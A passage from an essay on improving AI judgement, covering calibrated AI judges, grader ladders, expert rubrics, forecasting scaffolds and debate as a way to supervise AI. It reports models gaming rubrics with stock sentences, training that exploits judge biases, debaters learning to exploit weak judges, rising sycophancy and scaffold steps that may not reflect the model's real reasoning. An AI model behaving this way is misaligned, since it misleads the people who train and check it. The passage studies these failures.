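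Random mistakes by a judge mostly slow training down, but consistent biases lead the model to learn something false. Agnihotri and Kapoor list several biases that other researchers have found. Judges are overconfident, their verdicts depend on the order of the options, and a single meaningless token can fool some of them. A longer answer also has more chances to meet a criterion, so *MoReBench* also includes a score divided by the average length of a model's answers.

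Training makes these biases worse because it searches for answers with high scores. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus the judge's error, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in quality, and the other point is error. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality in this case. But if some rare kind of answer gets a very high score it doesn't deserve, training will find such answers and make them common, so quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it affects both reward models and AI judges.

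### A judge that reports its own uncertainty

In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor proposed a judge whose scores are calibrated probabilities. When uncertain, such a judge would give a middling score instead of a confidently wrong one, which should leave less for training to exploit.

Their judge is a model with about 26 billion parameters. It reads a problem and an answer, and gives a probability that the answer is correct without writing a critique. They ask the question twice with the options in opposite orders and average the results, which removes most of the bias from order. They then correct the average p with the formula

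r = σ(1.036 × log(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result back into a probability. The correction lowers a raw 50% to 36% and a raw 90% to 85%. The two constants come from 1,024 answers already marked right or wrong, although the paper's summary says that about a hundred are enough.

The researchers used the judge to train Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on mathematics problems. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training with the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. The judge never saw the correct answers, so a judge can sometimes replace an answer key. It is less clear whether the judge's calibration caused the improvement, because training with an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model reached 75.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The ordinary judge's calibration error on Qwen3-1.7B's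 answers during training was about twice as large (0.141 against 0.074).

The judge was also overconfident where good calibration would have mattered most. On problems that the small model usually got wrong, it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. In computer code, before correction, only 74% of the answers that it scored above 0.9 were correct. A hundred marked examples of code reduced the error there considerably, so developers can correct the judge if they have enough reliable marks.

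The experiment covers one training run in one subject, and the researchers' own company built the judge. On contestable questions, experts would have to supply the marks, so the judge would be predicting their approval. Such a judge would still be useful, because developers could have human experts mark the answers where its predictions are least certain and use it to mark the rest.

### The escalating ladder

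Expert feedback appears to limit models to the level of the experts. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an "escalating ladder" to get past this limit. Human philosophers would grade models on philosophical skill, and developers would train the models until they were somewhat better than most philosophers. Those models would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that.

The plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, an influential British moral philosopher. Many people can tell that Parfit's work is very good, though few could have written it. Carlsmith also wants developers to use this gap, by applying the best human judgement to arguments that no human could have produced. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies the idea to training in subjects without answer keys.

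The Parfit example is weaker than it looks because readers today know his reputation and other philosophers have spent decades testing his arguments. A better test would be whether a competent philosopher could pick out his best work from a set of unsigned texts that included fluent imitations.

There is some experimental evidence for this gap. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, models wrote their own lists of criteria for 100 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas. The lists from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% of the philosophers' criteria, but its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 54%. Its answers apparently left out many considerations that it could identify. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89%, and its answers scored 71%. However, a list naturally covers more points than an essay does, and the measure may mostly reward obvious points, since it barely separates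 a small old model from a leading one. Listing what an argument should consider is also easier than telling whether the argument works.

Experiments in which judges train other models provide limited evidence about the ladder, because the judge is usually the stronger of the two. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was about 15 times the size of the model it trained. Gunjal and colleagues tried a judge of the same size as their model. Without a rubric, it was the worst of the judges they compared, but with one it nearly matched the larger judges. However, stronger models had written the rubrics, so the judge still relied on their expertise.

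Graders also seem to get worse near the limit of their knowledge. When Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge scored an answer above 0.9, the answer was right 76% of the time on graduate-level science questions, compared with 94% on a broader test of knowledge. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study of sycophancy were also less reliable on harder misconceptions. A grader on the ladder would always be working near its limit. Tools such as critiques or debates between models might extend that limit, but we don't know by how much.

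Small errors could accumulate from one generation of graders to the next. Suppose the human philosophers judge every argument correctly, and each new generation of graders gets wrong 5% of the judgements that the previous one got right. After ten generations, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of the judgements are still correct. If each generation also corrects 20% of the mistakes it inherits, accuracy settles at 80%, where each generation adds as many mistakes (5% of 80%) as it removes (20% of 20%). If each generation corrects only 1% of them, accuracy falls towards 17%.

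The number of generations therefore matters less than whether anything corrects the mistakes. Greater ability might correct them, since a better philosopher can spot errors in her teachers' work. Regular checks by human experts would help on arguments the experts can still follow. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests building several ladders with different models and trusting them where they agree, but this wouldn't catch mistakes they all share. If the first human graders slightly preferred long, cautious essays, every ladder could inherit the preference and strengthen it.

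He admits that the ladders may never converge. The ideal Kantian philosopher, who judges actions by principles, might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, who judges them by their effects on welfare. He replies that enough competence in biology lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true, and that enough competence in philosophy may let a person see that some moral theories are true. But biologists could discover their errors through fossils, breeding experiments and later DNA, so the comparison holds only if argument alone can reveal errors in ethics.

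### When experts disagree

Some disagreement between experts is only noise, and developers can reduce it by averaging. Suppose two experts' marks for the same set of answers have a correlation of r. If their errors are independent, the average of k experts' marks will have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

with the average of another k experts like them. With r = 0.5, a panel of four reaches 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8. A model trained on many such marks can learn the standard that the experts share and apply it more consistently than any of them does. Auditors would struggle to confirm this, however. Even a model that had learned the shared standard perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.5 = 0.71 with a single expert's marks.

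Averaging doesn't help when experts belong to different schools of thought. If half a panel is Kantian and half utilitarian, the average mark represents a standard that nobody holds. The developers could instead keep only the criteria that both halves accept. In the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, both sides could accept that an answer should discuss the market cluster, state its confidence and leave out the 92 rejected hospital patients. They would not agree on whether it should say that the cluster favours a natural origin by a factor of 10,000 or by a factor of 3. Agreed criteria can therefore teach a model to cover the right considerations and avoid known mistakes, but not how much weight to give the disputed evidence.

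The choice of experts then determines which school of thought the model learns from. More than half of the *MoReBench* experts lived in the United States, and nearly three quarters were men. A second reviewer for each rubric reduces the influence of one person's opinions, but not of opinions common to the whole profession. For 150 cases, the experts wrote criteria based on one of five moral theories, to test whether a model reasons well as, for example, a Kantian, a utilitarian or a follower of Aristotle. Training on such criteria could partly offset the experts' shared opinions by making a model good at several kinds of moral reasoning without favouring one, but a user who wanted to know what to do would still have to choose between them.

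Carlsmith raises the possibility that there is no correct choice. Different alien species might converge on the same way of judging whether a technology is safe, because they could eventually observe which judgements were right. They might not converge in ethics, where the right way to extend an idea such as manipulation to a new case may depend on facts about human beings. If so, a panel of experts helps set the standard as well as applying it. This is a problem for the escalating ladder. A generation of models that drifted from human ways of reasoning could become more skilled and consistent while moving further from what people would endorse, and no outside fact would reveal the drift.

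Carlsmith therefore wants training examples to come from the best human reasoning, particularly from people who have to apply a principle to a new case in practice. He thinks these examples would be more useful than the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. One source would be the records of a hospital ethics committee deciding on an unusual request. Such records would also include the reasoning of people other than philosophers.

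### Learning the rubric instead of the skill

A model can meet a criterion without doing the reasoning that the criterion is meant to reward. In the COVID-19 example, it could get full credit for the first criterion by adding a stock sentence about why people disagree over the cluster, and then ignore the disagreement when choosing its probability. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did something similar when they answered an AI reviewer's criticisms with caveats.

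The wording of rubrics can also change scores a great deal. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* found that 44% of the human-written rubrics in *MoReBench* broke the project's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average, even though the answers were the same. Training a model on the original rubrics would have partly taught it the experts' particular phrasing.

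The same study found that the models' lists contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' lists. The philosophers may have missed important considerations, and their rubrics would then give a model no credit for raising them. But some of the extra points may be relevant without being important, and a model that recites every relevant point is a poor adviser. Developers could have experts review the extra points and add only the good ones to the rubrics, which would take less time than writing every rubric from scratch.

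Changing the rubrics regularly would make them harder to game, and so would using some criteria only for tests. The audit would still be needed, because fresh experts who read whole answers can notice when a paragraph includes all the right points but doesn't support its conclusion.

### What a dataset would cost

The estimate below is for a dataset of 1,000 contestable questions, the size of *MoReBench*, and assumes that experts earn $100 an hour. The time for discussion is based on the critique dataset of Cooper and colleagues, whose raters spent a combined total of up to about 45 hours on 52 critiques. The other times are guesses.

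| Task | Assumption | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | 2 hours per question | 2,000 |
| Review by a second expert | 1 hour per question | 1,000 |
| Discussing disagreements | 0.9 hours per question | 900 |
| Audit after training | 200 new questions, 2 answers each, 2 experts, half an hour per answer | 400 |

The total is 4,300 hours, or $430,000. Recruitment and management might add a quarter, bringing the cost to about $540,000. The work would take 53 experts about two weeks each. A dataset of 5,000 questions, with the same audit, would cost about $2.5 million. If experts charged $300 an hour or needed three times as long, these costs would triple.

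These sums are small for a leading AI company, so money probably hasn't held the idea back. It is harder to find questions on which experts agree about the reasoning, and to know whether training on them improves anything beyond the rubric score. A pilot with 100 questions and the full audit would need about 800 hours of expert time and cost roughly $100,000. If the fresh experts couldn't tell the trained model's reasoning from the original model's, developers would have good reason not to pay for the other 4,900 questions.

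## Can software built around a model make it reason better?

Anyone with a paid account can build scaffolding, the software around a model, whereas expert ratings improve a model only if someone trains on them. Scaffolding leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any improvement has to come from better information, from abilities the model had but wasn't using, or from mistakes that cancel out.

### Search and source checking

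In the simplest scaffold, a model receives a question and a search engine. It writes a query, reads the results, and searches again for whatever is missing until it is ready to answer. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured how much search helped a forecasting system they had built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the system's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with it.

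When the model had to write three queries in advance and couldn't follow up, it scored 0.1174. When it also had a weaker search engine, it scored 0.1217, hardly better than with no search. Earlier researchers had found that search didn't help models forecast, and Alur and colleagues think crude searching partly explains this. Another reason is that the earlier tests often gave the model the current market price, which already reflects most of the news.

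Search mattered far more in a live test in August 2025. On 64 questions that resolved within days, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Without search it did worse than always answering 50%, presumably because it answered confidently from out-of-date knowledge. The sample is small, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Search also brings in pages that are wrong, out of date or written to mislead, so some scaffolds have another model check each page. The checker in the Bridgewater system had the fairly easy job of flagging search results that gave away events from after the forecast date. The researchers checked 502 results by hand and found that it had missed 9 of the 25 leaks and raised 65 false alarms. Leaks were rare enough that this barely affected the scores. But the checker missed more than a third of these simple dating errors, so a similar one shouldn't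 be trusted to judge whether a study's methods are sound.

More searching also does little for disputes like the one over COVID-19's origin, which depend on how much the known evidence proves.

### Splitting a question into parts

A forecaster who has read forty articles still has to turn them into a number. According to Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, models usually list points on each side and then choose a probability that doesn't follow from them in any visible way. Their scaffold, AuditForecast, makes the model work in three steps:

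1. Find a base probability from a suitable quantitative model, such as one based on how much a share price normally moves in a week.
2. List relevant facts that the base probability doesn't already include, and merge or drop any that overlap.
3. Give each remaining fact a multiplier, which is an estimate of its Bayes factor. A formula then multiplies the odds.

Suppose the question is whether a company's shares will close above $100 on Friday, and the base probability is 30%, or odds of 0.43. The model gives a multiplier of 2 to news that a regulator has approved the company's product and a multiplier of 0.8 to news of a rival's price cut. The odds become 0.43 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.69, which is a probability of 41%.

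Cao and colleagues compared this with an ordinary scaffold that lets the model think and search freely. The questions came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and resolved in April and May 2026. The table gives Brier scores.

| Model | Polymarket, ordinary | Polymarket, AuditForecast | Kalshi, ordinary | Kalshi, AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 0.1603 | 0.1420 | 0.1699 | 0.1284 |
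| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1387 | 0.1270 | 0.1280 | 0.1074 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1028 | 0.0870 |

AuditForecast improved every score, and GPT-5.4 with the scaffold also beat the market prices on both sites. On Polymarket, GPT-5.4-mini with AuditForecast did better than the full GPT-5.4 without it. The scaffold also outperformed much more expensive "deep research" agents, which plan long investigations and use sub-agents to search, so more elaborate scaffolds don't always work better.

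The improvement depended on the subject. With GPT-5.4 on Polymarket, the score for cryptocurrency questions improved from 0.1599 to 0.1257, but the score for sports only moved from 0.2538 to 0.2517, no better than always answering 50%. Well-understood statistical models of prices can supply a good starting point. There is no such model for the origin of a virus, because the base probability depends on which past outbreaks and laboratory accidents someone decides to count.

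The method also fails if the model counts the same fact twice. If the model in the share-price example listed the regulator's approval and the excited press coverage of it as separate facts, each with a multiplier of 2, the odds would rise from 0.43 to 1.71 and the probability to 63%. Counting the approval once gives 46%. In AuditForecast, the same model lists the facts and checks them for overlap, so if it misses an overlap when listing them, it may miss it again when checking.

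### Averaging independent attempts

A model asked the same question ten times will give somewhat different answers, because it picks its words partly at random and may run different searches each time. A program can average the answers, but this helps less when their errors are similar.

Suppose each attempt has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two attempts have correlation r. The variance of the average of n attempts contains n terms for the attempts themselves and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

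[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.6 and n = 10, this is v(0.6 + 0.04) = 0.64v. With a hundred copies it is 0.604v, and it stays above 0.6v however many copies are used. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to only about one and a half independent forecasters (1 / 0.64 = 1.56).

The copies share errors because they have the same weights and often find the same articles. Averaging reduces errors that only one attempt makes, such as missing an article, but if all ten copies repeat a popular myth, the average will too. Making the attempts more different helps more than adding more of them. The average of three attempts with a correlation of 0.3 has a variance 0.53 times that of a single attempt, which is lower than any number of attempts with a correlation of 0.6 can reach.

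In the Bridgewater experiment, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. The expected score of an average is the score that infinitely many runs would get, plus the variance between runs divided by the number of runs. The two scores therefore imply a variance of 0.0042 / 0.9 = 0.0047, so individual forecasts typically differed from their average by about 7 percentage points. Averaging infinitely many runs would score about 0.1135, only 0.0005 better than averaging ten. That remaining 0.1135 comes from errors that the runs share and from uncertainty that nobody could have removed.

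Developers can sometimes correct a shared error if they know its direction. Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too close to 50%, giving perhaps 60% to events that deserved 85%. They corrected this by multiplying the log odds of each averaged forecast by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 70% into 81% and leaves 50% unchanged. The score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger gain than averaging had produced.

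This correction would be risky on contestable questions. The researchers knew the outcomes of the events their models forecast, so they could tell that the models were hedging. The models that Damani and colleagues trained with right-or-wrong rewards were instead overconfident on factual questions. If a model gives a 70% probability that COVID-19 had a natural origin, nobody can tell without a known outcome whether that should be 81% or 60%.

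Combining different kinds of forecaster works better than adding copies. On a harder set of 1,610 forecasts, the Bridgewater system scored 0.126 and market prices scored 0.111. A mixture that gave the system a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either, because the two made different mistakes. Mixing models from different companies may help for the same reason. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and others in which the combined forecasts of twelve models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. But companies train their models on much of the same public text, so twelve models are probably worth far fewer than twelve independent forecasters.

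### Critics

Instead of averaging, a scaffold can have another model read all the attempts and decide which reasoning is best. This sounds better than an average, which counts a careless attempt as much as a careful one. Alur and colleagues tried several versions:

| How the ten forecasts became one | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picked the best one | 0.1191 |
| A model read them all and wrote its own | 0.1168 |
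| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| A model found the disagreements, searched for evidence on them, and revised the average only if confident | 0.1125 |

The supervising model did worse than simple arithmetic when it could only reread the forecasts, partly because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. It did better when it could look things up, such as which of two forecasters had the right base rate. The improvement from 0.1140 to 0.1125 may be partly luck, though, because the same report gives two scores for a single run, 0.1182 and 0.1199, which differ by slightly more than the improvement.

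Correct criticism can also fail to help. For example, the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied responded to an AI reviewer's criticisms by adding caveats.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and reply to each other, and a judge reads the exchange and decides. This gives each model a reason to find the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2018 proposal by Irving and others for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

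*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a claim was true, questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides over three rounds, and then judged again. In other sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

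People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Sceptics gained about 7 percentage points from debate, as much as people with mainstream views. But sceptics also improved with the single adviser, so for them the difference between the two methods wasn't significant. Debate also improved people's calibration. Their Brier score was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with the single adviser, though 0.231 is only slightly better than the score from always saying 50%.

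The single adviser was a weak baseline because it argued for the wrong answer so often. People finished with the correct answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a better adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would have led to more correct answers than debate did. Debate is therefore more useful as protection against a bad adviser than as an improvement on a good one. That protection can be valuable, since about half the people who began with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it.

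Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single adviser.

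The gain looks larger than it is because the judges started below the 50% they would have got by guessing. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the subject. The percentages also imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the difference between 57.6% and 48.8% has a standard error of nearly 8 points and could easily be due to chance. The result agrees with the COVID-19 study but adds only modest support to it.

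### When the judge is a model

Automated debate would be much cheaper, and a company could run it millions of times in training. Carro and colleagues had models judge the same debates. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
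| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the improvement in GPT-5.2 and the sharp decline in Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer far more accurately than the human judges, so a debate added little useful information and exposed them to clever arguments for the wrong side. This fits earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

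In another part of the experiment, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4, given this instruction, was 13.1% accurate before the debate and 8.1% accurate after. The model may have kept the false belief only because it was told to, so this result is weak evidence of how models revise beliefs of their own.

In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such roles and 70.1% for human judges. The studies differed in topic, models and instructions, so it is hard to say why playing a role helped in one and not in the other.

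Panels of judges showed the same pattern as averaged forecasts. When human judges voted, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Having people discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Among AI judges, seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three.

In panels of three copies of the same model that had to agree, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with only 5% for judges in the majority, so judges were apparently following the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of seven drawn from several companies' models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to adopt a right answer than to abandon one.

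A scaffold that uses debate should therefore have different models vote separately, and let people judge where possible. It could also keep only the confident verdicts. When Carro and colleagues counted only human judgements made with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy after debate was 74.0%, compared with 61.3% across all human judgements.

Both studies used only claims with established answers, because researchers could not otherwise have counted the correct judgments. The public argued about masks, for example, but scientists had measured how well they work. On a contestable question, debate may help a judge see the best case on each side, but no one has shown that it brings judges closer to the truth.

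### Records that other people can build on

A debate transcript usually helps only the person who reads it. The next person to ask the same question has to start again, and so does the model. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (June 2026), Sourbut, Jacobson and the Future of Life Foundation announced the foundation's competition for methods that preserve an investigation so that others can check and extend it. The prizes ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, out of a fund of about $200,000.

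Besides the questions about COVID-19 and eggs, FLF chose a nearly settled one, whether the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. This question is difficult because the argument that the collider is safe depends on a large body of physics that few people can follow.

The foundation divides the work into three layers, a division that *A Full Epistemic Stack* had already set out. The collider case shows how they fit together:

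- **Ingestion** turns papers, interviews and web pages into separate claims, each with its source. One claim would be that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it.
- **Structure** records how claims bear on each other. An objection is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. A reply is that very dense stars would have stopped the fast ones too, and those stars still exist.
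- **Assessment** estimates how much to believe, and what to investigate next. Here it should show that the reassurance depends more on the dense stars than on the Earth's own survival.

If a model misreads a paper during ingestion, the later layers will treat the mistake as a sourced claim, and a neat diagram may make it more convincing. The record also goes out of date unless someone maintains it. In the assessment layer, the model still has to judge how strong each argument is.

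A shared record has an advantage over a long answer because a reader can correct one claim and see which conclusions depended on it. Keeping a record can also help the model, as it did in the forecasting experiment by Ye and colleagues.

*Judging Criteria*, the foundation's guide for judges, lists seven qualities an entry should have. It should help a thoughtful person reason better about the case, work on other subjects, produce something that other investigators can extend, and improve as models do. It should also explain its method, withstand sources meant to mislead it, and offer new insight into the problem. Judges have to compare each entry with what an ordinary deep research tool produces on the same question, and try the method on a question that interests them. They should prefer a rough prototype with a clear method to a polished one that nobody can follow.

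These are sensible standards, especially the comparison with existing tools, but they rely on the judges' impressions. A clear map of an argument can make readers feel better informed without making their beliefs more accurate. The foundation could check for this the way Rahman and colleagues tested debate. It could give one group of readers the record and another an ordinary research tool, then ask both about points that often mislead newcomers, such as the 92 early hospital cases that researchers rejected.

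Entries closed on 19 July 2026, and the foundation doesn't seem to have announced any winners yet. So the competition shows what one funder thinks would help, but not yet whether anyone can build it.

### Are scaffolds easier to inspect and steer?

Goldhaber is optimistic that such systems will be easier to steer towards good reasoning than the models inside them. A scaffold consists mostly of written instructions, rules and saved records that people can read, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument. If AuditForecast gives a bad forecast, a reader can see whether the base probability was wrong or one piece of news got too large a multiplier. If the model keeps overrating the same kind of news, the developer can limit the multiplier for that kind of news the same day, and undo the change if forecasts get worse. Retraining a large model takes far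 longer and may change its other behaviour.

However, the model may not have reached its answer through the steps it shows. It could settle on 41% first and then choose multipliers that produce it, and the arithmetic would still be correct. Developers can test for this by changing one piece of evidence and repeating the forecast. The report probably reflects how the model reached its answer if only the multiplier for that evidence changes, but not if the other multipliers shift to keep the result near 41%.

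Large scaffolds are also hard to inspect. Ten agents that each run dozens of searches can produce more text than anyone will read. People would then rely on another model to summarise the text, and would have to trust that the summary included what mattered.

The main objection to Goldhaber's case is that a scaffold can't supply judgement the model lacks. Every search query, multiplier and verdict still comes from the model. In the COVID-19 dispute, a scaffold could combine all the Bayes factors correctly, but it couldn't determine whether the one for the market cluster should be 3 or 10,000. The Bridgewater results support this objection, since the supervising model couldn't improve on an average by reasoning more about the same material.

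But models often have abilities that they don't use by default. Zyskind's assembled answers about open research questions and Andrews and Sarkar's single request for all the stock probabilities both worked because the model could already do each step and the scaffold made sure that it did.

This suggests that developers can predict whether a scaffold will help by asking the model for each step separately, several times and in different words, and having experts check a sample of the answers. If the individual judgements are good, organising them should improve the final answer. If the model's answer to the same step is 3 in one conversation and 10,000 in another, the scaffold will usefully reveal the inconsistency but won't fix it.

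### Better models, and training on the results

As models improve, companies build some of the functions of scaffolds, such as planning and searching, into the models themselves. A developer who spends a year on a scaffold may find that the next model does as well without it. The short lead that specialised forecasting systems have over general models also suggests that a scaffold's advantage may be temporary.

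The AuditForecast results don't yet show the benefit disappearing for stronger models. On Polymarket, the scaffold improved the scores of both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger GPT-5.4 by 8% or 9%. On Kalshi, it improved both by about 15%. On FutureX, a third question set, it barely helped GPT-5.4-mini (0.1223 to 0.1211, where lower is better) but helped GPT-5.4 much more (0.1274 to 0.0922). Two models from one company can't establish a trend, but a stronger model may sometimes benefit more from a scaffold because it carries out each step better.

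Some parts of a scaffold should also stay useful longer than others as models improve. Any model needs search to learn what happened after its training ended. A shared record will still help people check an answer, however good the model is. Instructions that remind the model to consider both sides will probably become unnecessary first.

Developers can also use a scaffold to produce training data. They could have a model make ten forecasts for each question, then train it to give the average in a single attempt. If this worked perfectly, one run would be as accurate as the average of ten. But the model would also learn the errors that all ten runs shared, and repeating the process wouldn't remove them. Correcting them would require something from outside the model, such as fresh search results, another company's model or real outcomes.

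Debate can also provide a training reward. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. In one, by Wells and others, reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, by Kenton and others, training through debate reduced this kind of exploitation compared with an ordinary AI judge. These results are encouraging, but AI judges can become less accurate after a debate, as Gemma-3-4B clearly did and Claude Sonnet 4 may have. Training with such a judge could reward the more persuasive side instead of the more accurate one.

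Training a model on a scaffold's results also loses some of what Goldhaber likes about scaffolds. Once the model has learned to produce the final probability directly, reviewers may have no list of multipliers to inspect and developers no single rule to change. Developers could keep running the scaffold on a sample of questions and compare its answers with the trained model's. Where the two disagreed, a human reviewer could start by checking the scaffold's written steps.

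## Can judgement be improved without raising other capabilities too?

Better judgement would make an AI system a better adviser, but also better at building AI. Much of research is deciding which problem to work on, what the existing evidence shows and when to abandon an idea. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied failed mainly at judging evidence, so fixing that fault would remove a major obstacle to automating AI research.

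Wei Dai posed a dilemma to Goldhaber. If good judgement in fields with little feedback requires models that learn from a few examples, as people do, then achieving it would speed up AI in general. Dai asked how people working on good epistemics could avoid succeeding before the world was ready in other areas, such as alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If good judgement doesn't require learning from fewer examples, somebody has to show another way to achieve it.

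### How far would the gains spread?

Of the ways to improve judgement, greater data efficiency would also improve the widest range of other capabilities. A model that could learn ethics from a hundred cases could presumably learn chip design from a hundred cases too. It would gain most in areas where examples are scarce, such as long AI research projects, which may take months to produce one result.

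Rewarding honest confidence seems to raise other capabilities much less. The calibration term that Damani and colleagues added to the reward made models much better calibrated but changed their accuracy only slightly, both on the training subject and on others. This is the clearest evidence that judgement can be improved separately, at least for calibration. The experiments didn't cover long projects, though, where better calibration might raise capability by helping a model identify which of its results to recheck.

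The effect of curated feedback on other capabilities is harder to predict. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training a small model on chat requests improved its coding about as much as training on mathematics did. A leading model might gain far less, but the result shows that feedback on open-ended questions can improve other skills. The effect probably depends on the subject. Expert feedback on moral dilemmas should help a model with AI research less than expert feedback on whether an experiment supports its conclusion, although Dai would like models to have both skills.

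Goldhaber suggests in a footnote that scaffolding, in the form of systems of agents, is likely to carry less risk of directly improving models. That is right, since a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights. But developers can train the next model on a scaffold's output. A scaffold that helps a model weigh evidence about eggs may also help it weigh evidence about training methods. FLF wants competition entries to use methods that work on other subjects, so a winning entry should be general by design. The footnote therefore gives a reason to expect improvements to spread more slowly to other capabilities, but not to expect that they won't spread.

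A scaffold's side effects can also differ between models, so those measured on one model may not hold for another. *I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding*, a pre-registered study of six leading models, found that the same scaffold made one model less sycophantic and another more sycophantic.

Some gains in judgement may require no new ability. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith treats the disposition to do philosophy well as an elicitation problem, where the developer has to get a capable model to use the ability it already has. Zyskind's assembled answers about open research questions are a small example. Elicitation is attractive because it leaves the model's underlying ability unchanged. But Carlsmith describes the task as one version of eliciting good "conceptual research", and an AI company could use the same techniques to get better ideas for its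 next model.

### Do judgement scores rise with general ability?

Sound judgement would not need separate work if it improved automatically with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for such a link in 26 chat models. They combined each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into the single capability score that best summarised how the models differed, which accounted for 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on tests of safety and truthfulness.

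The table shows some of the rank correlations. A value of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means more capable models tend to behave worse. The two calibration measures are compared with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, instead of the capability score.

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.96 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
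| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting sycophancy | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so TruthfulQA measured much the same thing as a general exam. Sycophancy, however, got worse as models became more capable.

The two calibration measures give such different results because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. As in the calculation for RLCR, it is the average of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where q is the stated confidence and p is now the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Only the first part measures calibration, and the square root of its average is the calibration error in the table. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always claims 99% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.0081 + 0.09 = 0.098. A second model is right 60% of the time and always claims 60%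 confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident model does much better on this measure. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing treatments of a single model, but consider it highly misleading as a measure of calibration across different models.

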